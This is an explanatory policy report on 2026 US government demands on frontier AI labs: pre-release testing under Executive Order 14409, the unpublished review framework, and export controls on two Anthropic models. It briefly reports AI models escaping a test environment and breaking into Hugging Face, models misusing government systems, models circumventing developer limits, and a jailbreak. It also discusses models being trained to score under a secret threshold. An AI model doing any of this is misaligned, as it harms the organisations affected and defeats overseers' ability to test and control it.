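# US government demands on AI labs for access to future frontier models, and what they mean for customers

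## Frontier models, their release and the government bodies involved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. The companies that develop these models, called labs, sell access to businesses, governments and the public. During 2026 the United States government began asking American labs to show it their strongest models before release and to let it help choose the first users. In one case it barred people who are not US citizens from accessing two models. A business that runs its products or daily work on one lab's models now depends on the government's decisions as well as the lab's.

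"Frontier" does not refer to a fixed level of ability. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called it a moving benchmark in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A policy on frontier models therefore tends to affect the newest product, often the one customers are waiting for. The Center counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

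### From internal use to general release

A lab's own staff are the first to use a new model. They use it for research and programming while they build its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Government testers may use it next, before any outside users do, which is called pre-release access. The model then goes to trusted partners, which are organisations given early access, such as security firms or companies that run critical infrastructure. At general release, any paying customer can use it.

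The time between limited and broad release varies widely. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026, and by July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April and was still restricting its use in early June. The public can also lose access to a released model, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them on June 12.

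That reversal was possible because the models ran on servers that the lab controlled, whether it owned or rented them. The customer's software sends a task over the internet and gets an answer back, but the customer never holds the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the model. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without the lab's help. Buying through a cloud company changes little, because the cloud company keeps the weights on its own machines and has to obey the same orders.

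A lab that serves a model can, on a government's orders, filter requests, refuse accounts by country or identity, and switch the model off within minutes. Once the public has downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and a skilled user can train the safeguards out. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on June 16, 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of the model that US government testers published after the weights were public. A customer who runs downloaded weights on its own hardware does so without the lab's support, but no later order can switch the model off remotely.

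### Policy before June 2026

Federal interest in testing frontier models predates the Trump administration. In 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from leading developers to test the safety and security of their models, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). That October President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

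The requirement lasted about fifteen months. President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025, calling it overly burdensome and bad for innovation, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Three days later he told senior officials to end all of his predecessor's measures regulating advanced AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took this step as the start of the administration's hands-off period.

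Voluntary testing continued after Biden's order was repealed. The order had also led to an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department, which set up testing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the commercial potential of AI, with model evaluations continuing. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) cited a spokesperson as saying that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were still running on updated terms. Five of the largest American developers had therefore agreed to government testing before the June executive order. CIO Dive reported in June that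 the announcement of the May agreements had disappeared from the agency's website without explanation.

Mythos changed the administration's mind. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in code, which helps defenders repair software and attackers break into it. Anthropic at first gave it only to a small group of critical infrastructure companies, in a programme named Project Glasswing. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, those companies reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. Klare points to two further causes: evidence that advanced models were getting around the limits their developers had set, and a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Claude. According to Klare, any policy aimed at a single model also faces a difficulty, because experts soon saw that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar abilities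 or would have them before long.

### Who does what in Washington

The Commerce Department controls exports, so it can forbid a company to supply a technology to foreigners, and it used this power on June 12. It also contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that includes CAISI. The testers who rely on the labs' goodwill therefore belong to the same department as the officials who can shut a model off.

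CAISI negotiates the voluntary agreements, runs unclassified evaluations and is the industry's main point of contact in government. Its evaluations focus on whether a model could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing usually uses machines cut off from the public internet, so some testers may be running a copy of the weights, though the announcement doesn't specify the arrangement. Experts from other departments participate through the TRAINS Taskforce, which had members from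 more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, it uses classified testing to determine when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", the category for which the government seeks early access. The Treasury and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, work with the NSA on the tests and the framework for access.

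The Office of the National Cyber Director is a White House office that coordinates cyber policy across the government. CIO Dive lists it among the bodies that helped set the criteria for early access. Its director, Sean Cairncross, has since taken on a larger role because of what has happened to CAISI.

CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In late September 2026 Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that agencies were applying the change unevenly. News agencies were using the centre's new name by October 12, but the older abbreviation is still in use, even on the centre's own web page. The centre remains the industry's main contact, and its voluntary testing agreements continue.

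The centre's chain of command has changed more than its duties. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to those two men. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed both points from the news website The Information, which cited a White House official and a senior Commerce official. In November the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke wrote in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Burke cited two former government officials who asked not to be named, and the White House did not answer specific questions. The two accounts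 rely on different sources and agree on the direction of the change, so the shift is fairly well supported, but a formal transfer out of the Commerce Department is not.

Critics told Burke that the White House might soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, both of which it lacks. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Draft legislation from the House Science Committee (2026) would set out duties for the centre and allow a study of moving it within the department. The most immediate loss for customers is that the centre has stopped publishing its research, so a company choosing between two American labs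 cannot currently look up how their newest models did in the government's tests. Congress began asking in August why publication had stopped.

### Four demands

The government has asked labs for four different things, and they affect customers in different ways.

The US government wants to test the model, as in the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. For customers, this means at most some delay before general release.

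The government also wants to influence who else gets a model. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. Customers outside such a group have to wait while others, possibly including their competitors, use the model.

A third demand is that labs deny access to people of certain nationalities, as the June 12 order did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This can be a bigger problem for a firm than delay, because some of its employees may be legally barred from using a tool that their colleagues use.

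Finally, the government asks for promises about future conduct. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord under which the companies would set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and create a board committee to read the audit reports. The signatories included leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Such promises can affect models that do not exist yet, so customers cannot judge the promises' effect from current products.

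### Five degrees of force

Any of these demands can arrive with more or less compulsion behind it. The useful test is what a lab loses by refusing.

| Degree | What refusal costs the lab | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | No stated penalty | Under Executive Order 14409 the government may ask for up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it |
| Agreed promise | Reputation and goodwill, if the lab breaks its word | The September 29 accord, which Trump called "morally binding" |
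| Contract term | The government's business | In contract talks in February 2026 the Pentagon insisted that it alone sets the rules for its use of AI products, as Klare reports |
| Order | Legal penalties for the company it names | The Commerce Department's export controls of June 12 |
| Statute | Legal penalties for every company the law covers | No federal statute expressly requires pre-release access; the Defense Production Act, behind the 2023 reporting duty, is the nearest precedent |

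In May 2026 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Contract terms therefore reach all eight, and each has government business to lose. Anthropic's case suggests that the loss can go beyond a single contract. When the company insisted on limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. Anthropic is contesting this in court.

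Official language is a poor guide to how binding a demand is. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government and other systems, the leaders of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes them calling the process "not optional". But they named no penalty or means of enforcement, and the only instrument they cited was a memorandum of understanding with the labs, so the requirement is an agreed promise on the scale above.

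An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it binds a private company only where a law gives the president that power. Biden's 2023 order used such a law. Trump's Executive Order 14409 does not, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing, so it only makes a request of the labs. The trade site PPC Land, in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, found the same logic in both orders, that the government should see powerful models before the public does. Both orders do make that demand, but on paper the newer one has less force. The Center for American Progress maintains that Biden's rules were modest compared with what Trump's administration has built, because it counts the June 12 export controls as a threat behind every later request. It calls the result de facto licensing, a system in which labs need government approval in practice though no law requires it.

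## Access before release under the June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets out a voluntary procedure for labs to give the government access to frontier models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). If a lab follows the procedure, its customers may have to wait weeks for a model that is already finished.

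Most of the order is about protecting computer systems from hackers. Trump told agencies to secure their own networks and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the repair of software flaws. He also told CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Section 3, which covers access before release, stems from the same concern about hacking.

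### How a model becomes "covered"

Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to build the system. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST. CAISI is part of NIST, so it had only an advisory role in designing the system, although it already had testing agreements with the labs.

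The procedure begins with a classified benchmark that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning how good it is at hacking. CAISI also tests for help with biological and chemical weapons under its own agreements, but the order doesn't mention either. As the order is worded, a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as covered.

The NSA director sets the capability threshold at which a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model qualifies, since a lab is only to "engage the Federal Government" to find out. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took that decision to be the NSA director's too.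 This reading is more likely, because the threshold is classified and hardly anyone else could apply it.

The lab starts the process, and it can do so while the model is still under development. Section 3 does not let an agency start it against the lab's wishes. But the order sets no deadline for the government's answer, and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A lab may therefore have to plan a launch without knowing whether its model is covered. Its customers know even less, because the order does not require any agency to publish the names of covered models.

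### What the 30 days are counted from

Once a model counts as covered, the lab can let the government use it for up to 30 days before the planned release "to other trusted partners". So the period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be well before general release.

Several published accounts wrongly count the 30 days back from public release, including Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, written for universities. The difference can double a customer's wait. Suppose a lab has a model ready on April 1 and gives the government the full 30 days.

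| | With a trusted-partner stage | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Government access begins | April 1 | April 1 |
| Trusted partners get the model | May 1 | No such stage |
| General release | June 1 | May 1 |
| Days from government access to general release | 61 | 30 |

Counting back from the general release date in the first column would start government access on May 2, a day after the trusted partners got the model, so the government would lose its head start over them.

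The month with trusted partners is an assumption, because the order sets no limit on that stage. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 13 days with partners before its public debut, which Forlini dated to July 9. If the imaginary model also spent 13 days with partners, its general release would move up to May 14, 43 days after the government first saw it.

The second column also rests on an inference, because the order does not cover a model released to the public without going to trusted partners first. The natural reading is that the first release of any kind takes the place of the partner release. A lab could argue that without a partner release there is no date to count from, but this matters little while the whole procedure is voluntary.

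Thirty days is the maximum, so a lab that takes part could offer a week. Testing also doesn't have to add to the customer's wait, because government testers can work while the lab is still building safeguards. But officials have made this overlap less likely. At a meeting on August 4, they encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day. The closer a model is to launch when testers get it, the more of the testing period adds to the customer's wait.

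A government test in the last month before release would also come too late to catch or prevent problems that arise while a lab is using the model internally. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Nolan reported that OpenAI's researchers traced the episode to early May, when software agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another.

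### Protections for the lab's secrets

An unreleased model is among the most valuable things a lab owns, and a thief could steal it by copying the weights. The order therefore makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the risk that someone with permission to handle the model steals or leaks it. A requirement on use could stop an agency that received a model for testing from using it for anything else.

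Trump left the agencies writing the framework to define "appropriate." The order also doesn't specify whether access means a copy of the weights or a connection to the lab's servers, and the risk of theft is very different in the two cases.

Section 5 contains a standard provision that the order creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court. If testers kept a model for 45 days, the lab could not sue under the order for a breach of the 30-day limit. It would need a contract or another law. Compliance with the limit therefore depends largely on officials wanting labs to keep taking part.

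### The clause on licensing

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" that labs would have to meet before developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a new model. Preclearance would require a lab to get the government's approval before each release.

The disclaimer means only that section 3 creates no licensing power. Officials can still use their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress called the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the disclaimer. They are hard to reconcile with its spirit, but its wording doesn't cover the department's use of a separate authority. The disclaimer therefore doesn't guarantee customers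 that the government won't act against a released model.

### The drafts and the cancelled signing

In early May the administration was considering something stricter. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), one plan would have made Pentagon safety testing compulsory, but only for models that federal, state and local governments use.

Politico then reported on a vetting system that could have imposed requirements on the big AI companies more generally. A White House economic adviser publicly confirmed that a review was under discussion and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's testing of medicines, which takes years. Other aides distanced themselves from the idea within a day. *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), a Politico article reposted by Simple News Channel, quoted a senior official who called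 supporters of regulation "sort of the minority of the bunch".

By May 21 the plan was voluntary, and the debate had shifted to how long the review should last. *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026) cited a CNN report that one draft gave the government 90 days and that officials were still discussing the timing. According to EDUCAUSE, industry representatives objected that 90 days would slow product releases. The final version cut the period to 30 days, which EDUCAUSE considered its most significant change.

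It is hard to tell when the 90 days were cut. Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed order nearly identical to it. The leaked draft may still have had 90 days, with the White House changing little besides that number, or the 90 days may have come from an older draft that officials had already dropped. Gizmodo quoted the same disclaimer from the leaked draft, so the disclaimer was not a late concession.

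Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recounted that Trump had been due to sign the order on May 21 and that the White House had invited top AI executives. He pulled out hours beforehand. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, attributed this to reported concerns from David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Gizmodo, citing Politico, gave a different explanation: the top chief executives could not come, and their companies would have sent more junior people to the photo opportunity.

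The guest list and a dispute over policy could both be part of the explanation. The dispute is the better explanation if the window shrank from 90 days to 30 between May and June, but if the text hardly changed, the guest list explains more than it might seem to. Trump eventually signed the order in private.

### What is known of the August framework

The order only outlines the procedure. The details are in a separate voluntary framework, which the agencies had to design within the same 60 days. On August 3, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework had been ready by the August 1 deadline but would not describe its contents (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

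Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft and sent in edits in late July, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Politico. On August 4 the White House went through the document with a larger group. Forlini's sources placed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies at the meeting, while Nolan's source recalled only a handful of companies in the room when officials discussed the framework. Attendees left without a copy. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the pages, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), dated September 9, so the companies have largely been working from memory.

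The public therefore knows the framework's contents only from unnamed people recalling a document they could not take home. Their accounts agree on the main points. They describe a covered frontier model as a closed model, meaning one whose weights the lab keeps to itself, that has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework apparently defines neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national security risks". One person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know when you're making a new" frontier model.

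The order covers a model if it passes a threshold in a hacking test, but the phrase "national security risks" could include much more, including the weapons risks that the order leaves out. Perhaps the classified threshold determines which models are covered, and the looser phrases only tell companies when to get in touch. Outsiders can't check this without the framework's text. They also can't check whether the framework counts the 30 days from the same date as the order.

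Axios reported in August that the government would store submitted models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. "Employees" would also have limited access to the model during the 30 days. Nolan took this to mean the lab's own staff. If that's right, the review would do much more to a lab than delay its launch, because engineers who use the new model to write code would have to go back to the old one for a month. But the word could equally refer to government employees, whose access would be limited as part of the protection against insiders.

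For now, the framework does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Axios reported an explicit statement that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. Officials told companies that they were considering adding open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The exemption helps customers who rely on downloaded weights, because no government review delays the next version. It is odd as a security measure, because the government can still act against a closed model after release, as it did in June, while testing an open model could keep its weights from people who would misuse them only if it happens before release.

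In September, Axios' sources still did not know how a lab should approach the government or who would review the models. The final text had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

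### The dispute over secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold. It doesn't classify the framework, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it either, and the White House has used that gap to avoid publishing it. A White House official told Axios on August 3, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

Mitchell reported two defences of this position, national security and the fact that the document is still evolving. TechRadar reported that the White House argued parts of the evaluation need to stay secret. That argument is persuasive for the tests themselves. A lab that knew the exact tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service that saw them would learn which hacking abilities American officials fear most.

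The critics mostly accept this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". The disagreement is over the procedure: who may take part, who decides, how long it takes and what a lab can do about a decision against it. An adversary would seem to gain little from knowing how many days a lab waits for an answer, and the administration itself published the 30-day limit in June.

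The second defence, that the framework is still changing, is weaker, because agencies often publish drafts and revise them. It may matter more legally. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold some documents they produce before reaching a decision. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested the framework on the grounds that it is final, telling Mitchell that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records". The White House official's remark that the framework was complete by the deadline supports Hammond's argument.

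Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 and sued them on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) specifies that the request excludes the classified benchmark and threshold. The group asked for the text of the framework, the terms and names of the participants, the legal authority behind it and the criteria for access. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July without naming any member companies. The group wants a preliminary injunction, an early court order, because each new model passes through the process under rules that outsiders cannot see, and information about them may be stale within weeks. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the supporting declarations.

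In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of August 3, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators asked the administration nine questions and requested answers within 30 days. They asked about the standards and legal authority for restricting a model, whether a company could present evidence or appeal, and how officials would avoid cutting off American customers and foreign employees who pose no risk. They raised commercial concerns as much as constitutional ones, arguing that customers who cannot predict whether they will keep access to American models may avoid building them into critical work, and that some will turn to Chinese models.

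Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The signatories ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. They granted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, structure and operational details. They pointed out that Congress was working on AI legislation without having seen the rules already in use.

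The letter also said that a framework only the largest companies have seen could entrench their models, and Stan (2026) made the same case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A lab close to the frontier that wasn't invited is at a clear disadvantage, because it can't plan for a review whose terms it doesn't know. The effect on makers of open models could go either way. Nolan found some observers who thought the exemption would help companies catch up, and others who feared that customers would prefer closed models that look government-approved. A customer would be unwise to treat a government review as a seal of quality, because the results stay private. CAISI stopped publishing because administration officials told it to pause while agencies implement the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed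 a Wall Street Journal report.

The government's silence also hurts outside safety researchers, who cannot tell whether the official review looks for models that break out of their test environments. They may duplicate its work or leave a gap that they assume the government has filled. Protect Democracy's lawyers contrasted this silence with the response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the break-in on August 26, and the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day.

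None of this persuaded the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still did not know, beginning with which models the framework covers. The September 29 accord did not provide this information. It is a separate document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

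## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Within hours, the company switched both off for all customers worldwide.

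In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to the company claimed that the government then approved the release, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

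The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a technique that gets the model to do what its safeguards should block. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, wrote that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

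Accounts of what happened next are not entirely consistent. An administration official told Axios that the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, failed, and then sent the letter. Anthropic's statement mentions no such request. Reuters' source said the administration contacted the company that same Friday, which would have given Anthropic less than a day to respond before the order came. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, put the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes.

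### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic chose a general shutdown because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick had not ordered one.

An AI company knows little about its users. People open an account with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for their nationality, and a commercial virtual private network can make them appear to be in another country, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* observed. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have stopped many people abroad, but not foreigners inside the United States, whom the order also covered.

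Business accounts are even harder to sort. Many companies reach Claude through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic can see which company's account a request comes from, but not who typed it, and sometimes an automated agent wrote it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the order could apply to foreign employees and contractors who used the models only indirectly, through a sales platform or a coding tool.

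Anthropic could have asked users to declare their citizenship, but some would have lied, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply. With so little time, only a total shutdown was certain to satisfy the order. Reddie noted that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it did extend a restriction on foreigners to American customers. A political motive is more plausible for Mythos 5, which only a few organisations had, than for Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people. But those few organisations also employ foreigners, and when Lutnick let some of them use Mythos 5 again on June 26, he exempted their foreign employees as well.

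Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### "Foreign national" or "foreign person"

The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). On the first night, Anthropic wrote that the letter covered "any foreign national", while Axios wrote of "foreign persons". Under US export law, the choice of term determines whether millions of permanent residents are covered.

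Reporters then obtained copies of the letter. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quoted the central sentence, which requires a licence before Anthropic provides the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Anthropic had paraphrased the letter's term "foreign person" as "foreign national".

The paraphrase is common. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its researchers, notes that people often use the two terms as synonyms. Officials do this too. *Deemed Exports FAQs*, guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), begins with "any foreign national" and then exempts permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. Lutnick's letter of June 26 refers to "foreign national employees". Anthropic's statement agrees with the letter if it is read with those exemptions,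 but taken literally it made the order sound wider than it was.

*Definitions*, the opening section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 in the U.S. Code, defines a foreign person as anyone who isn't a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also includes companies and other bodies, unless they are incorporated in the United States or organised to do business there.

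The phrase "any destination worldwide" sets a separate test based on where the model goes, regardless of who receives it. The table applies each test to four users. The last column is based on the assumption that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, which is the weakest part of the government's case.

| User | If the test were "not a US citizen" | If the test were "foreign person" | Under the letter as written |
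|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen working in Paris | Free to use it | Free to use it | Licence needed, because Paris is a foreign destination |
| Permanent resident in California | Barred | Free to use it | Free to use it |
| Engineer in Texas on a work visa | Barred | Barred | Licence needed |
| US-incorporated subsidiary of a French company | Unclear, since the test describes people | Free to use it as a company | Free to use it as a company, but not for staff on visas or the head office in Paris |

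A US citizen in Paris loses access only because of the order's phrase about destinations, which Anthropic's summary left out. A reader who relied on the summary would have assumed that US citizens kept access wherever they were.

The engineer in Texas falls under the rule on deemed exports. When a company shares controlled technology with a foreign person in the United States, the rule counts this as sending it to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Normally the country matters, because a company may need a licence for a Chinese engineer and none for a British one. Lutnick's letter applied to every country, so the two engineers were in the same position. An engineer with refugee status could have used the models.

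The French company's subsidiary is treated according to where it is incorporated, regardless of its French ownership. A manager in Paris who logged in through the American subsidiary's account would still be a foreign person in a foreign place. The letter also restricts "transfer (in-country)", which in export law means a transfer within a single foreign country, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains in its list of the regulations Lutnick cited. Axios rendered the phrase as "domestic transfer", which would wrongly suggest a ban on passing the models between two American companies.

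None of this would have let Anthropic keep the models available, because it knew no more about its users' permanent residency than about their citizenship. But the distinction matters a great deal for Anthropic's own staff, whom it can identify and many of whom may be permanent residents.

### How one letter can impose a licence requirement

Under export controls, a company usually looks up its product on a public list, checks the rules for the destination and applies to BIS for a licence if it needs one. BIS runs this system under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

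When BIS decides that certain exports carry too much risk, it can bypass the list by sending one company an is-informed letter. From then on, the company needs a licence for those exports, even if it didn't before. The public gets no notice and no chance to comment. The company applies through a BIS website, mentioning the letter, and the requirement lasts until BIS revises or withdraws it.

BIS had used such letters fairly often before June, mostly to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented. A supplier barred from selling to one Chinese factory can comply by dropping that customer, but the letter to Anthropic named no buyer and covered nearly everyone outside the United States.

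Lutnick relied on two legal powers, one in a regulation and one in a statute, and neither fits the order comfortably.

#### The rule on military intelligence

The regulation is section 744.22 of the EAR, which BIS created through BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). It is meant to keep American products away from the military spy agencies of hostile states. The current text, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, works as follows:

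1. The product must be "subject to the EAR", which is the regulations' term for falling under BIS's authority.
2. There must be a link to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or one of a further group of countries. The agencies the rule names include ones in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.
3. The feared user must be an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Alternatively, the feared use must be work on military equipment that supports such an organisation.
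4. A company that knows its product is going to such a user or use needs a licence without any letter. If the company doesn't know, BIS can still impose the requirement by informing it of an "unacceptable risk" that the product will end up there.
5. BIS then reviews any application with a presumption of denial.

The fifth step made the offer of a licence almost worthless because, under the rule Lutnick cited, any application from Anthropic was expected to be denied.

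The harder problem is the order's scope. The rule lets BIS require licences for "specific exports" because of a danger from about ten countries, but Lutnick applied it to all exports to every country. Another law firm, Mayer Brown, accepted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign spies some factual basis. But it found no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

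The order's breadth can reasonably be defended as a guard against "diversion", which the rule covers as well as direct sale. But that argument supports identity checks or a complete shutdown better than it supports a ban on foreigners. An officer in Moscow can open an account that seems to belong to a nurse in Norway, and if Anthropic can't tell them apart, any foreign account might be the officer's. The same officer could also pretend to be in Ohio, though, and R Street pointed out that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

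#### The law on emerging technologies

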